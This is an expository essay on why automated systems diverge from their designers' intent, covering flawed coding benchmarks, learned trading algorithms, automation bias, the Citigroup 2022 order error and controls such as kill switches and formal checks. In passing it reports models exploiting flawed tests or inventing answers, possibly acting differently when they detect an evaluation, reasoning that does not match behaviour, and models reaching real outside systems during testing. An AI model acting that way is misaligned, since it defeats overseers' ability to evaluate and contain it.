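Clearer instructions help. Telling models to skip any task they could not solve reduced invented answers in the empty-file setting to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Forbidding the specific exploit by name nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on coding. The researchers expect such warnings to work less well in practice, because an operator can forbid only the exploits that someone has thought of.

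### When the tests are wrong

In those coding settings, the researchers put in the wrong test on purpose. Developers also write wrong tests by accident, and a model's score then depends partly on their mistakes. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models. For each one, the model gets a real problem report and the code it concerns, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

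OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier collection. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that they missed. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

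Some tests were too narrow. In one problem they required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for more than the description asked, such as the repair of three faults when it gave only one. OpenAI chose problems that o3 had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the total.

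A model could also pass a flawed test because its training data had included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mentioned the setting. A company that chose a model by its score would therefore have based its choice partly on what the model remembered from training.

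OpenAI had some interest in blaming the tests, since progress on them had slowed, but it published examples that other programmers can check. More generally, tests can fail to specify the intended behaviour even after several experts have approved them. A developer who trained a model on the narrow tests would reward it for guessing a hidden name and penalise working fixes that used a different one.

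Developers can also be wrong about the environment in which they test a model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems because the test environments did not work as staff had believed.

### Whether a learned system can act as designed

A trained model behaves as coded, like any other program. The collector's model also behaves as specified, because it finds the claims that bring in the most money within 30 days. The overcautious trading algorithms do not behave as specified, because their objective was profit and each passed up profit it could have made. That objective was what a trading firm would want, and the mistake can occur without a bug in the Q-learning code. Training can therefore create a gap between the objective and the behaviour that is neither a specification error nor an ordinary implementation error.

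It seems reasonable to say that a learned system acted as designed if its developers intended the behaviour and tested for it. A high score on the objective is not enough. People still chose the objective, the data and the tests, and decided to use the result, so they are not excused just because nobody designed a particular behaviour.

Trading programs that learn from data would complicate the reasoning in the Quoine case, where the Singapore judges looked at what the programmer knew because the programs were deterministic. Once random exploration ends, a Q-learning trader is also deterministic, since it always places the same order in the same situation. But its programmer could know every line of the training code and still not know that it would learn to punish a competitor. A court that asked only what the programmer had in mind would usually find that they had not considered the behaviour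 in dispute. It could instead ask what the firm had tested and what it saw once trading began.

### What explanations and tests can tell an operator

Explanation methods are meant to show which inputs affected a model's output. For the debt collector, such a method might show that an old address raised a claim's ranking. This would be useful, but it would not reveal that people with old addresses were paying money they did not owe. Someone would have to suspect this and check the claims. Different methods can also identify different inputs as the most important, as lenders find when they explain credit refusals.

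A model may be hard to understand even when people can read all of it. A researcher could print all 46,500 entries in a Q-learning trader's table, and each would be a simple estimate of profit. No single entry would show collusion, because collusion comes from how the two programs' tables interact in a particular market.

Language models can describe their reasoning, but the description may not match what they do. Tran and Yu found that most of the models that wrote about starting price wars never started one. Many companies also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it.

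Tests of behaviour can answer some questions that explanations cannot. Tran and Yu trained one version of a small language model to set prices against a rival that copied its last price, and another version against a rival that undercut it. When each version competed with a copy of itself, both pairs earned almost the full profit of a cartel. The researchers then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price by 10%. The other seller ignored the cut in the pair trained against the copying rival, but matched it in full in the pair trained against the undercutting rival. Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, and nobody could have learned this from the profits.

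But a test covers only the situations that someone tries. In the second pair, a price cut of 5% or less was still profitable, but a cut of 20% was not, so a tester who tried only one size of cut could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 random test cases, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an operator that makes 10,000 decisions a week would get 100 of them wrong.

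A model may also behave differently when something in a test reveals that it is a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

If a model passes a test, that is also weak evidence that the next version will, even if the training code stays the same. Tran and Yu ran the training against the undercutting rival nine times, changing only the random numbers it used. Four of the nine models enforced high prices against copies of themselves.

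## Why operators notice too late or stop the wrong thing

Tests will miss some faults, so an operator also has to catch them while the system is running. A signal has to appear, such as a strange total or a complaint. Someone then has to notice it, work out the cause, decide what to do, and do it. Harm builds up the whole time. If it builds up at a steady rate,

harm = rate of harm × (signal + noticing + diagnosis + decision + action),

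where each term in the brackets is the time that step takes.

### A fault that lasts half an hour and one that lasts a year

Suppose that a faulty trading program loses $100,000 a minute, and that a faulty benefits program wrongly refuses 20 people a week.

| Step | Trading fault | Eligibility fault |
|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | 1 minute | 10 weeks |
| Someone notices it | 4 minutes | 16 weeks |
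| Diagnosis | 20 minutes | 12 weeks |
| Decision | 4 minutes | 10 weeks |
| Action | 1 minute | 4 weeks |
| Total delay | 30 minutes | 52 weeks |
| Harm | $3 million | 1,040 wrongful refusals |

The trading firm loses $2 million of its $3 million total while its engineers diagnose the fault, so it would save the most by halting the program before they finish. At the benefits agency, half the time before the correction passes before anyone notices a problem. Installing the correction in one week instead of four would spare only 60 people.

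Counting refusals also understates the harm, because each person keeps losing money until the agency finds and pays them. If each should receive $300 a week, those refused during the year have waited 26 weeks on average by the end of it, and together they have lost

1,040 × 26 × $300 ≈ $8.1 million.

Halving the delay would halve both the number of people affected and their average wait, which would cut the loss to about $2 million. Correcting the program stops new refusals but doesn't repay the people already refused, so the agency still has to review their cases.

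### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the human steps in this sequence are so slow. She wrote that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. Those are the rare, hard cases, and the operator now meets them without the daily practice that used to prepare them.

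Her examples came mostly from industrial plants and aircraft. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. When the readings look odd, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they have just corrected it badly.

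Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Before automation, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. At the hypothetical trading firm, spending 15 minutes to learn what the system was doing would cost $1.5 million.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether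 the results look acceptable.

An alarm failed in this way in 2021 at the London trading business of the American bank Citigroup, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators. That January, Citigroup's programmers switched off some checks in an order router because another system already made them. Because of a bug, this also switched off a check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. The monitoring staff did not notice, because the disabled check produced no alerts.

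The exchange spotted the orders at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff asked a trading desk for approval to cancel them and had stopped them by 14:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493. At 600 a second, that many orders take about 30 minutes, so they probably began at around 14:15, roughly 12 minutes before anyone noticed, and continued for another 18 minutes afterwards.

Bainbridge argues from examples and measures little. Her argument applies less to teams that deal with small faults every day, since frequent alarms give them practice. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, but nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined. She thought it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024)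 extend her point, arguing that training, procedures and design can each worsen the problem they are supposed to solve.

### Whether a human reviewer catches bad advice

Many automated systems only recommend a decision, and a person approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. Having a person approve every decision should prevent harm, because they see each mistake before it takes effect.

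Having a person review a program's recommendations works only if the reviewer rejects wrong ones at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10% without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, the reviewer stops five mistakes, lets 45 through and overturns 95 correct recommendations. A manager who saw 100 rejections might think the review was thorough.

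*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

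The researchers made up the suggestions, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not last long in a hospital. But the high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the problem, because doctors would have even less reason to doubt a product that made fewer mistakes.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They used their discretion, but it did not filter out the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. One difficulty is that bias often shows only as a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer sees one at a time.

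Other studies find much less over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups more often rejected correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that a machine fails to report.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the task. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. This suggests that some of the bias in experiments comes from lack of effort. But Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias while reading mammograms, a real part of their work, so expertise alone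 does not prevent it.

The effort of checking seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Some studies find that people rely more on automation under a deadline and others find that they rely less, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

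An organisation that wants real review therefore has to make rejecting a recommendation about as easy as accepting it and give reviewers some information that the machine did not supply. It can measure how well the review works by slipping in known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, and the notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describe what happened almost minute by minute.

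A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, which left the bank with about $1.075 billion of exposure to a fall in share prices. The trader wanted to *hedge* part of this exposure (offset it with an opposite trade). The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

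The trader then checked a field that normally shows the order's value, calculated as the number of units times the previous day's index price. The data feed was down, so the program used a placeholder price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18, and the trader had to scroll to read the rest, 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings concerned *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the others concerned *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom and would not have helped much, since its only message was that the system lacked the market data to find the value.

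The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
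| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The desk had learned to expect meaningless warnings, which helps explain why the trader confirmed a $196 billion sale, though doing so is hard to defend. In November 2020, a trader there closed a pop-up about price limits that, by the trader's account, appeared often because of data problems. That time it pointed to a real fault, which a software update had introduced without anyone telling the desk. People also have good reason to dismiss a pop-up that takes one click to close and 40 screens to read.

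### Fourteen minutes of selling

The order went to an algorithm designed to spread it over the day, and selling began at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts, one for each unusually large order. The desk that normally monitored these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. The covering desk mainly served outside clients and did not pass on the alerts. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the selling stopped, and sent a reminder four hours later when nobody replied.

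The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at the desk's overall risk for another reason. The screen showed the bank short by $800 million, with the figure growing quickly, when it should have shown the $1.075 billion position from the client's trade. The trader went back to the order, tried several times to cancel it, and succeeded at 09:10:30. The regulators do not explain why the earlier attempts failed, although European rules already required such firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

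The selling lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds. The signal took six seconds to appear, noticing took about ten minutes, and everything after that took about three and a half. On average, Citigroup sold

$1.4 billion / 13.8 minutes ≈ $100 million a minute.

At that pace, cancelling three minutes after the start would have limited the sales to about $300 million. This is only a rough estimate because the real pace varied, but it shows that faster diagnosis would have helped much less than someone reading the alerts.

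Share prices fell across Europe, most sharply in the Nordic countries. They fell by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes (Nasdaq Stockholm, 2024). The exchange had automatic halts for individual shares, each with its own threshold, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel the trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash crash* (2022), and Citigroup lost $48 million.

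The loss could have been far larger, but the algorithm sold on a slow schedule and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled. The other controls that limited the damage also worked without anyone knowing the cause.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA said such a block in London would have stopped the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

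The trader did not know what the order would do, but Citigroup had received warnings about its controls. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately in the system the trader later used. The PRA also repeatedly raised weaknesses in the bank's controls between 2018 and 2022. Citigroup was fixing many of these problems, and the FCA treated the breaches as negligent or inadvertent, which suggests that the bank responded too slowly to the warnings rather than deciding to accept the risk.

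The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together, these fines exceeded the loss on the trade. The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's European arm €12.975 million, and Nasdaq Stockholm fined it 6 million Swedish kronor.

### How a wrong diagnosis makes things worse

While prices were falling, the covering desk phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out what had happened to the market. Its staff assumed the cause was external, as it usually is when a whole market falls. Meanwhile, their own monitoring screen linked the alerts to a single desk and trader. The mistaken assumption delayed them, but nobody acted on it.

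In May 2018, the same desk did act on one. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. The desk saw only the rejected purchase, and its software did not show that the two orders belonged together. The desk split the purchase into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares, with no price limit, into the closing auction. No sale balanced it, so the price jumped, then fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

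Splitting the order would have been sensible for an ordinary purchase. If the desk had done nothing, the transfer would have been late, but Citigroup would not have pushed up the price. Knight's engineers made a similar mistake when they restored old code they believed was safe.

A wrong repair can increase the rate of harm as well as the delay. Suppose that engineers at the invented trading firm change something after ten minutes, and the change triples the losses for the remaining 20. The fault then costs

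10 × $100,000 + 20 × $300,000 = $7 million

instead of $3 million. The change also makes diagnosis harder, because the engineers now see the effects of the fault and of their own repair together.

Halting the system carries less of this risk because engineers don't have to find the faulty program first. Knight's engineers, for example, could have disconnected a router.

### When to stop first and explain later

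Stopping also has a cost, and the alarm may be false. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the system is doing harm at a rate of *h* a minute, and that diagnosis will take *D* minutes. Stopping costs a fixed amount *f* plus *c* for every minute the system is off. If diagnosis takes equally long either way, it is better to stop first when

*p* × *h* × *D* > *f* + *c* × *D*.

For the trading firm, *h* is $100,000 and *D* is 20. If there is a 30% chance that the alarm is real, carrying on has an expected cost of $600,000. If a halt costs $50,000 plus $10,000 a minute in missed business, the total is $250,000, so the firm should stop even though the alarm is probably false. If the possible loss were only $5,000 a minute, the expected cost of carrying on would be $30,000, and the firm should keep trading while it investigates.

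Nobody will know these numbers exactly during an emergency, so it makes sense to estimate them beforehand and agree on who can stop the system without asking. Bainbridge gave a similar rule for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so it has to be kept stable. If a fault can wait several minutes, a person can handle it. Only an automatic response is fast enough for faults that do damage within seconds. If engineers cannot build a reliable one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

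Trading systems are somewhere in between. If Citigroup had halted all its trading that morning, it would have stopped the mistaken sales but also left the client's position unhedged. Each 1% fall in share prices would then have cost about $10.75 million. A halt can also leave customers' orders unfilled and keep a market maker from quoting prices as it is required to. If many firms halt together, as in May 2010, they can deepen a crash. An operator therefore needs a plan for its open positions as well as a way to stop its programs. Cancelling only the faulty order is better when someone can identify it quickly.

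For a benefits agency, stopping everything is usually the wrong choice. If its program pays 100,000 people $300 a week, a one-week halt withholds $30 million from people who may need it for rent and food. The eligibility fault wrongly refuses only 20 people in that time. The agency can instead keep paying existing claimants and have staff check new refusals before they take effect. That requires staff who can still do the checks by hand, and Robodebt had removed most manual checks. Pausing the recovery of old debts is much easier to justify, since the government can collect a valid debt later, while someone who has paid a false one may have gone without food or fallen behind on rent.

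## Practices and rules that narrow the gap

An emergency halt limits the damage from a faulty system but does not fix the fault. To prevent another accident, an operator has to check whether its rules express what it wants, whether the code follows those rules, and whether its staff know what the code does. Some methods for making these checks have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

### From intent to rules: STPA on an order router

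System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding unsafe or missing requirements before they cause an accident. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could lead to them, even if no part has broken.

For an order router like Knight's, the losses might be that the broker loses more money than it can afford, customers do not get the trades they asked for, and other investors trade at distorted prices. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as the broker holding shares no customer ordered.

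Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. The order desk passes parent orders to the router, the router sends child orders to an exchange, and the exchange reports which ones have traded. Operations staff watch the broker's positions and can halt the router. For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or continued for the wrong length of time. For the command "send a child order", the answers could be:

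| What goes wrong | Unsafe case | Constraint on the router |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The router stops while part of the parent order is unfilled | Report every parent order that it stops filling |
| Command given wrongly | The router sends a child order when the parent order is full | Never send more shares than remain unfilled |
| Wrong time | The router sends a child order before it knows whether the last one traded | Count unanswered child orders as if they had traded |
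| Continues too long | The router keeps sending child orders after the customer cancels | Stop as soon as a cancellation arrives |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons the router might break each constraint. It could send a child order for a parent order that has already been filled because its count is wrong, because reports from the exchange arrive late, because one server has older code, or because a flag means different things to two programs. They examine the staff's commands in the same way. Someone might fail to halt the router because the screen does not show the limit, or because nobody has said who has the authority to halt it.

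Knight's errors are easy to find after the accident, so this example does not show that STPA would have found them in time. But to arrive at the second constraint, an analyst only has to ask what happens if the router sends too much, which Knight did not ask when it reviewed its controls.

Leveson's best evidence for STPA comes from real projects. She reports that when it was applied to the American missile defence system, it found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that deployment was delayed by six months. This suggests that STPA finds problems other reviews miss, but she invented the method, and nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

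STPA helps only if the people in charge want to prevent the losses it identifies. An analyst applying it to Robodebt would soon have listed "people repay money they do not owe" as a loss and traced it to income averaging, but officials' own staff had already warned them of this.

### From rules to code: tests, review and proof

The second constraint in the table keeps executed child shares from exceeding the parent order, a limit that Knight's router broke. A test with one 500-share order would have caught Power Peg's fault, but it could easily miss a timing error, because every child order trades immediately in a simple test environment, whereas a real exchange may take a while to respond.

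Suppose that 400 of the 500 shares have traded and a child order for the last 100 is waiting at an exchange. A router that counts only executed shares will send another child order for 100. If both trade, the customer has 600 shares. To catch this error, a programmer can write a test that generates thousands of random orders, delays and cancellations and checks the invariant after each event. The programmer has to specify the invariant but doesn't have to think of the sequence of events that would violate it.

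A second programmer can also review the code, but two people often make the same mistake. In 1986, Leveson and John Knight, who had no connection with the trading firm, published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program. They ran each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some cases were hard for everyone. A reviewer is therefore more useful if they work out what the program should do before they read the code.

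*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that code meets its specification for every possible input. For this invariant, the proof is short. Let *Q* be the size of the parent order, *E* the shares executed so far, and *O* the shares in child orders that are still open at an exchange. The router may send a new child order for *n* shares only if

*E* + *O* + *n* ≤ *Q*.

*E* + *O* starts at zero. Sending a child order adds *n* to *O*, and the check keeps the total at or below *Q*. A trade moves shares from *O* to *E* and leaves the total unchanged, while a confirmed cancellation reduces *O*. Nothing else changes either number, so *E* + *O*, and therefore *E*, can never exceed *Q*.

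This covers every possible sequence of events, which no set of tests could do, but it assumes that an exchange never executes more shares than a child order requests and that only one check happens at a time. If two servers both find that *E* + *O* is 400 and each then sends an order for 100 shares, the total is 600.

Research on other software shows both the value and the limits of proving code correct. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested a range of compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs. The researchers found no wrongly translated code in the core of the CompCert compiler, which its makers had proved correct. But Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three other verified systems. False assumptions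 about what surrounded the proved code, such as the network and the operating system, caused these bugs.

Proof also takes a lot of work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system core with under 9,000 lines of code, spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof. Most firms could not do that much work for a whole trading system, but they could verify one short check that guards everything else. Even then, the proof would not show whether *Q* is the number the customer wanted.

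### Where the check belongs

The router should check the invariant before it creates a child order, and a separate gateway should check it again at the last step before the exchange. In outline, the gateway's code could be:

```
committed = executed[parent] + still_open[parent]
if committed + child.quantity > ordered[parent]:
    block(child)
    halt(router)
```

The gateway should get the ordered quantity from the system that accepted the customer's order, and its count of executed shares from the exchanges. If it took either number from the router, one error could disable both checks. Power Peg's count in the earlier sketch stayed at zero, and a gateway that relied on that count would have approved every order. The gateway should also block any child order whose parent order it cannot find. A firm should not install changes to the router and the gateway together, because one faulty installation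 could then damage both.

A single breach is enough reason to halt the router, because no market event, however unusual, can cause a correct router to buy more than the customer ordered. A breach means that either the router or the gateway is wrong, and a firm should not keep trading until it knows which.

The check would miss several of the accidents described earlier. Citigroup's trader entered the wrong parent order, so every child order could stay within it. In May 2010, the mutual fund company's algorithm sold the 75,000 contracts it was supposed to sell. The check also ignores price, and it would not stop a router from flooding an exchange with orders and cancelling them before they trade. Catching these faults requires limits on order value, price and message rate.

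In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, recommended almost exactly this check. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that firms should compare the total size of an algorithm's child orders with the parent order to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Limiting the size of each child order is not enough. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares, so nearly all would have passed any sensible limit.

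### From code to belief

Staff can check their beliefs about a program only if someone has stated what it should do. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at how well ten British firms that trade with their own money do this. In the best cases, a firm's inventory described each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, who could operate it, and the markets it traded in. Some inventories left out who could operate an algorithm, which is what colleagues most urgently need to know when something goes wrong.

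An inventory entry is more useful if it also says what the program does when something it needs is missing. For Quoine's Quoter Program, the entry might have read, "If it cannot get outside prices, it stops placing orders." Whoever wrote that would probably have wondered how anyone would find out that the program had stopped.

Recording the reasons for a rule reduces the cognitive debt that a team builds up as people leave. A comment can record the reason, but people can overlook it. The shop with the 23-hour retry limit could instead write a test with a simulated bank that discards payment numbers after 24 hours. If a newcomer changes the limit to 72 hours, the test fails, and the newcomer can read the reason in its name.

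Programmers should delete dead code. Those who hesitate to delete a routine can first record for a few months whether anything calls it, then remove it and keep a copy in the project's history. They should also never reuse its flags. Protocol Buffers, Google's widely used format for exchanging data between programs, lets programmers mark a deleted field's number as reserved, which prevents anyone from using it again. No controlled trial shows that deleting dead code prevents accidents, but a trial is hardly necessary, since a server cannot run code that is not on it.

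Rehearsing failures tests what staff believe about a system. A team can cut off a data feed in a test copy of the system, show colleagues only the symptoms, and time how long they take to respond. Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own live servers at random, so that engineers have to build services that keep running when a server fails. No team can rehearse every fault, but it can rehearse halting a system without knowing what is wrong, which helps with many faults.

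Rehearsals also carry some risk. In 2011, Knight issued real quotes based on data from a disaster exercise. A rehearsal therefore needs a limit that works even if part of it reaches the live system.

### Releasing a change

The usual protection against a slip during installation is to have a second person check the work, as the SEC recommended after Knight's accident. The best evidence about double checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often confirm a dose before giving it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checks prevent more errors than one. Double checks may still help, but a second person who expects the first to be right may add very little.

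A computer can check an installation by calculating a short fingerprint of the program on each server and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version. At Knight, this check would have shown that one of the eight servers did not match. The check has to count a server that does not respond as a failure, or it could also miss a server that the installation missed.

A *staged release* exposes a few users or servers to a change before the rest. Knight installed its code in stages, but the code handled no live orders until 1 August, when flagged orders could reach every server. Installing code in stages gives little protection unless its use also begins in stages.

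The FCA found that firms generally did this well. They introduced algorithms slowly and some sent small *pilot trades* to the market, which staff examined closely. How a firm distributes its pilot trades matters. If each of Knight's flagged orders had been equally likely to reach any of the eight servers, the firm would have needed 23 pilot orders for a 95% chance of testing the one without the update, since

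(7/8)²³ ≈ 4.6%.

Sending one order to each server would have taken eight orders. The pilot would also have needed a strict limit on total shares, because even a one-share order could start Power Peg.

Small pilot trades barely move the market, so an algorithm that reacts to its own effect on trading volume, as in the flash crash, could pass every pilot and still cause trouble at full size. Pilots are also unlikely to catch rare errors. A lender can check for these more effectively, as Wells Fargo could have, by running the old and new versions of its program on thousands of past applications and asking someone to explain every decision that differs.

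Some changes are so small that nobody thinks they need a test. ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change in what an algorithm does. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only when an adjustment changes its order size by more than 5%. Ten successive increases of 4% need no test, but afterwards the orders are

1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48

times their original size. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that the firm fully tested, instead of with yesterday's. Some firms in the FCA's review also went back through past changes to look for ones that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

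### Limits that hold when understanding fails

A hard limit works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, as Citigroup's hard blocks did in 2022. In response to that accident, ESMA studied firms' controls and then wrote guidance on these blocks. It wants traders to be unable to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, until others have reviewed the limit, and it says they should not be able to get round the block by splitting the order. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring an active step from the trader, such as retyping the order's details. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with far less effort. Retyping 58 million into the wrong field might not have helped, but it would have given the trader another look at the entry.

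Badly set limits also cause trouble. A limit that is too tight blocks so much legitimate business that staff press for exceptions, while one that is too loose never blocks anything. ESMA therefore expects firms to count how often each control triggers. A control that has not triggered for a year may be unnecessary, too loose or switched off, and a manager cannot tell which from the count alone.

A *kill switch* stops a program's trading and cancels its open orders. It should work from outside the program, since an out-of-control program may not respond to commands. A firm that rents an algorithm from a supplier needs its own switch, and ESMA says the firm should be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. American regulators are also asking banks how they can shut down their AI agents, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources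 say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources.

An *incident review* should look for other controls that could fail in the same way, as well as fixing the fault that caused the accident. For Citigroup's disabled duplicate-order check in 2021, the narrow repair is to switch the check back on and fix the bug that disabled it. In a wider review, the bank would also look for other checks that could stop working without anyone being able to tell. It could then send a deliberately bad order through a test route each morning and confirm that every check blocks it, which would reveal a failed check whatever the cause.

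Such reviews depend on people describing honestly what they did and why it seemed right, which they are less likely to do if the reviewers are also looking for someone to punish. The benefit of wider reviews is hard to measure because organisations that conduct them tend to be careful in other ways too.

### What trading rules require

The main American rule is the Market Access Rule, under which the SEC brought its case against Knight. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure, among other things. The controls must cover orders that are harmless one at a time but excessive over a short period, as Knight's child orders were. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, says in its guidance page *Market Access Rule*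 that brokers test the controls periodically and that the chief executive certifies them each year based on those tests.

The rule mainly covers the orders a firm sends out and has few requirements about whether anyone understands the program that produced them. That priority is sensible because limits on orders protect the market from all kinds of mistakes. FINRA has partly filled the gap by separately requiring people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with it.

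European law addresses understanding more directly. RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that use trading algorithms, requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the details. Firms must also test their algorithms, set limits on price, order size and message rates, and assess their own compliance every year. The trader responsible for an algorithm and a separate risk team that does not answer to the trader must both monitor trading as it happens. Britain kept its own version of the standard after it left the EU.

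Systems must also be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This requirement protects against overload, so it tests reliability in Leveson's sense. It does not test safety, because a router that passes could also send unwanted orders twice as fast.

All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate limits on orders, and their self-assessments against these rules had improved since a similar review in 2018. The weaker points mostly concerned understanding. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded, or did not understand the firm's controls. Some self-assessments left out parts of the standard, including the training of compliance staff.

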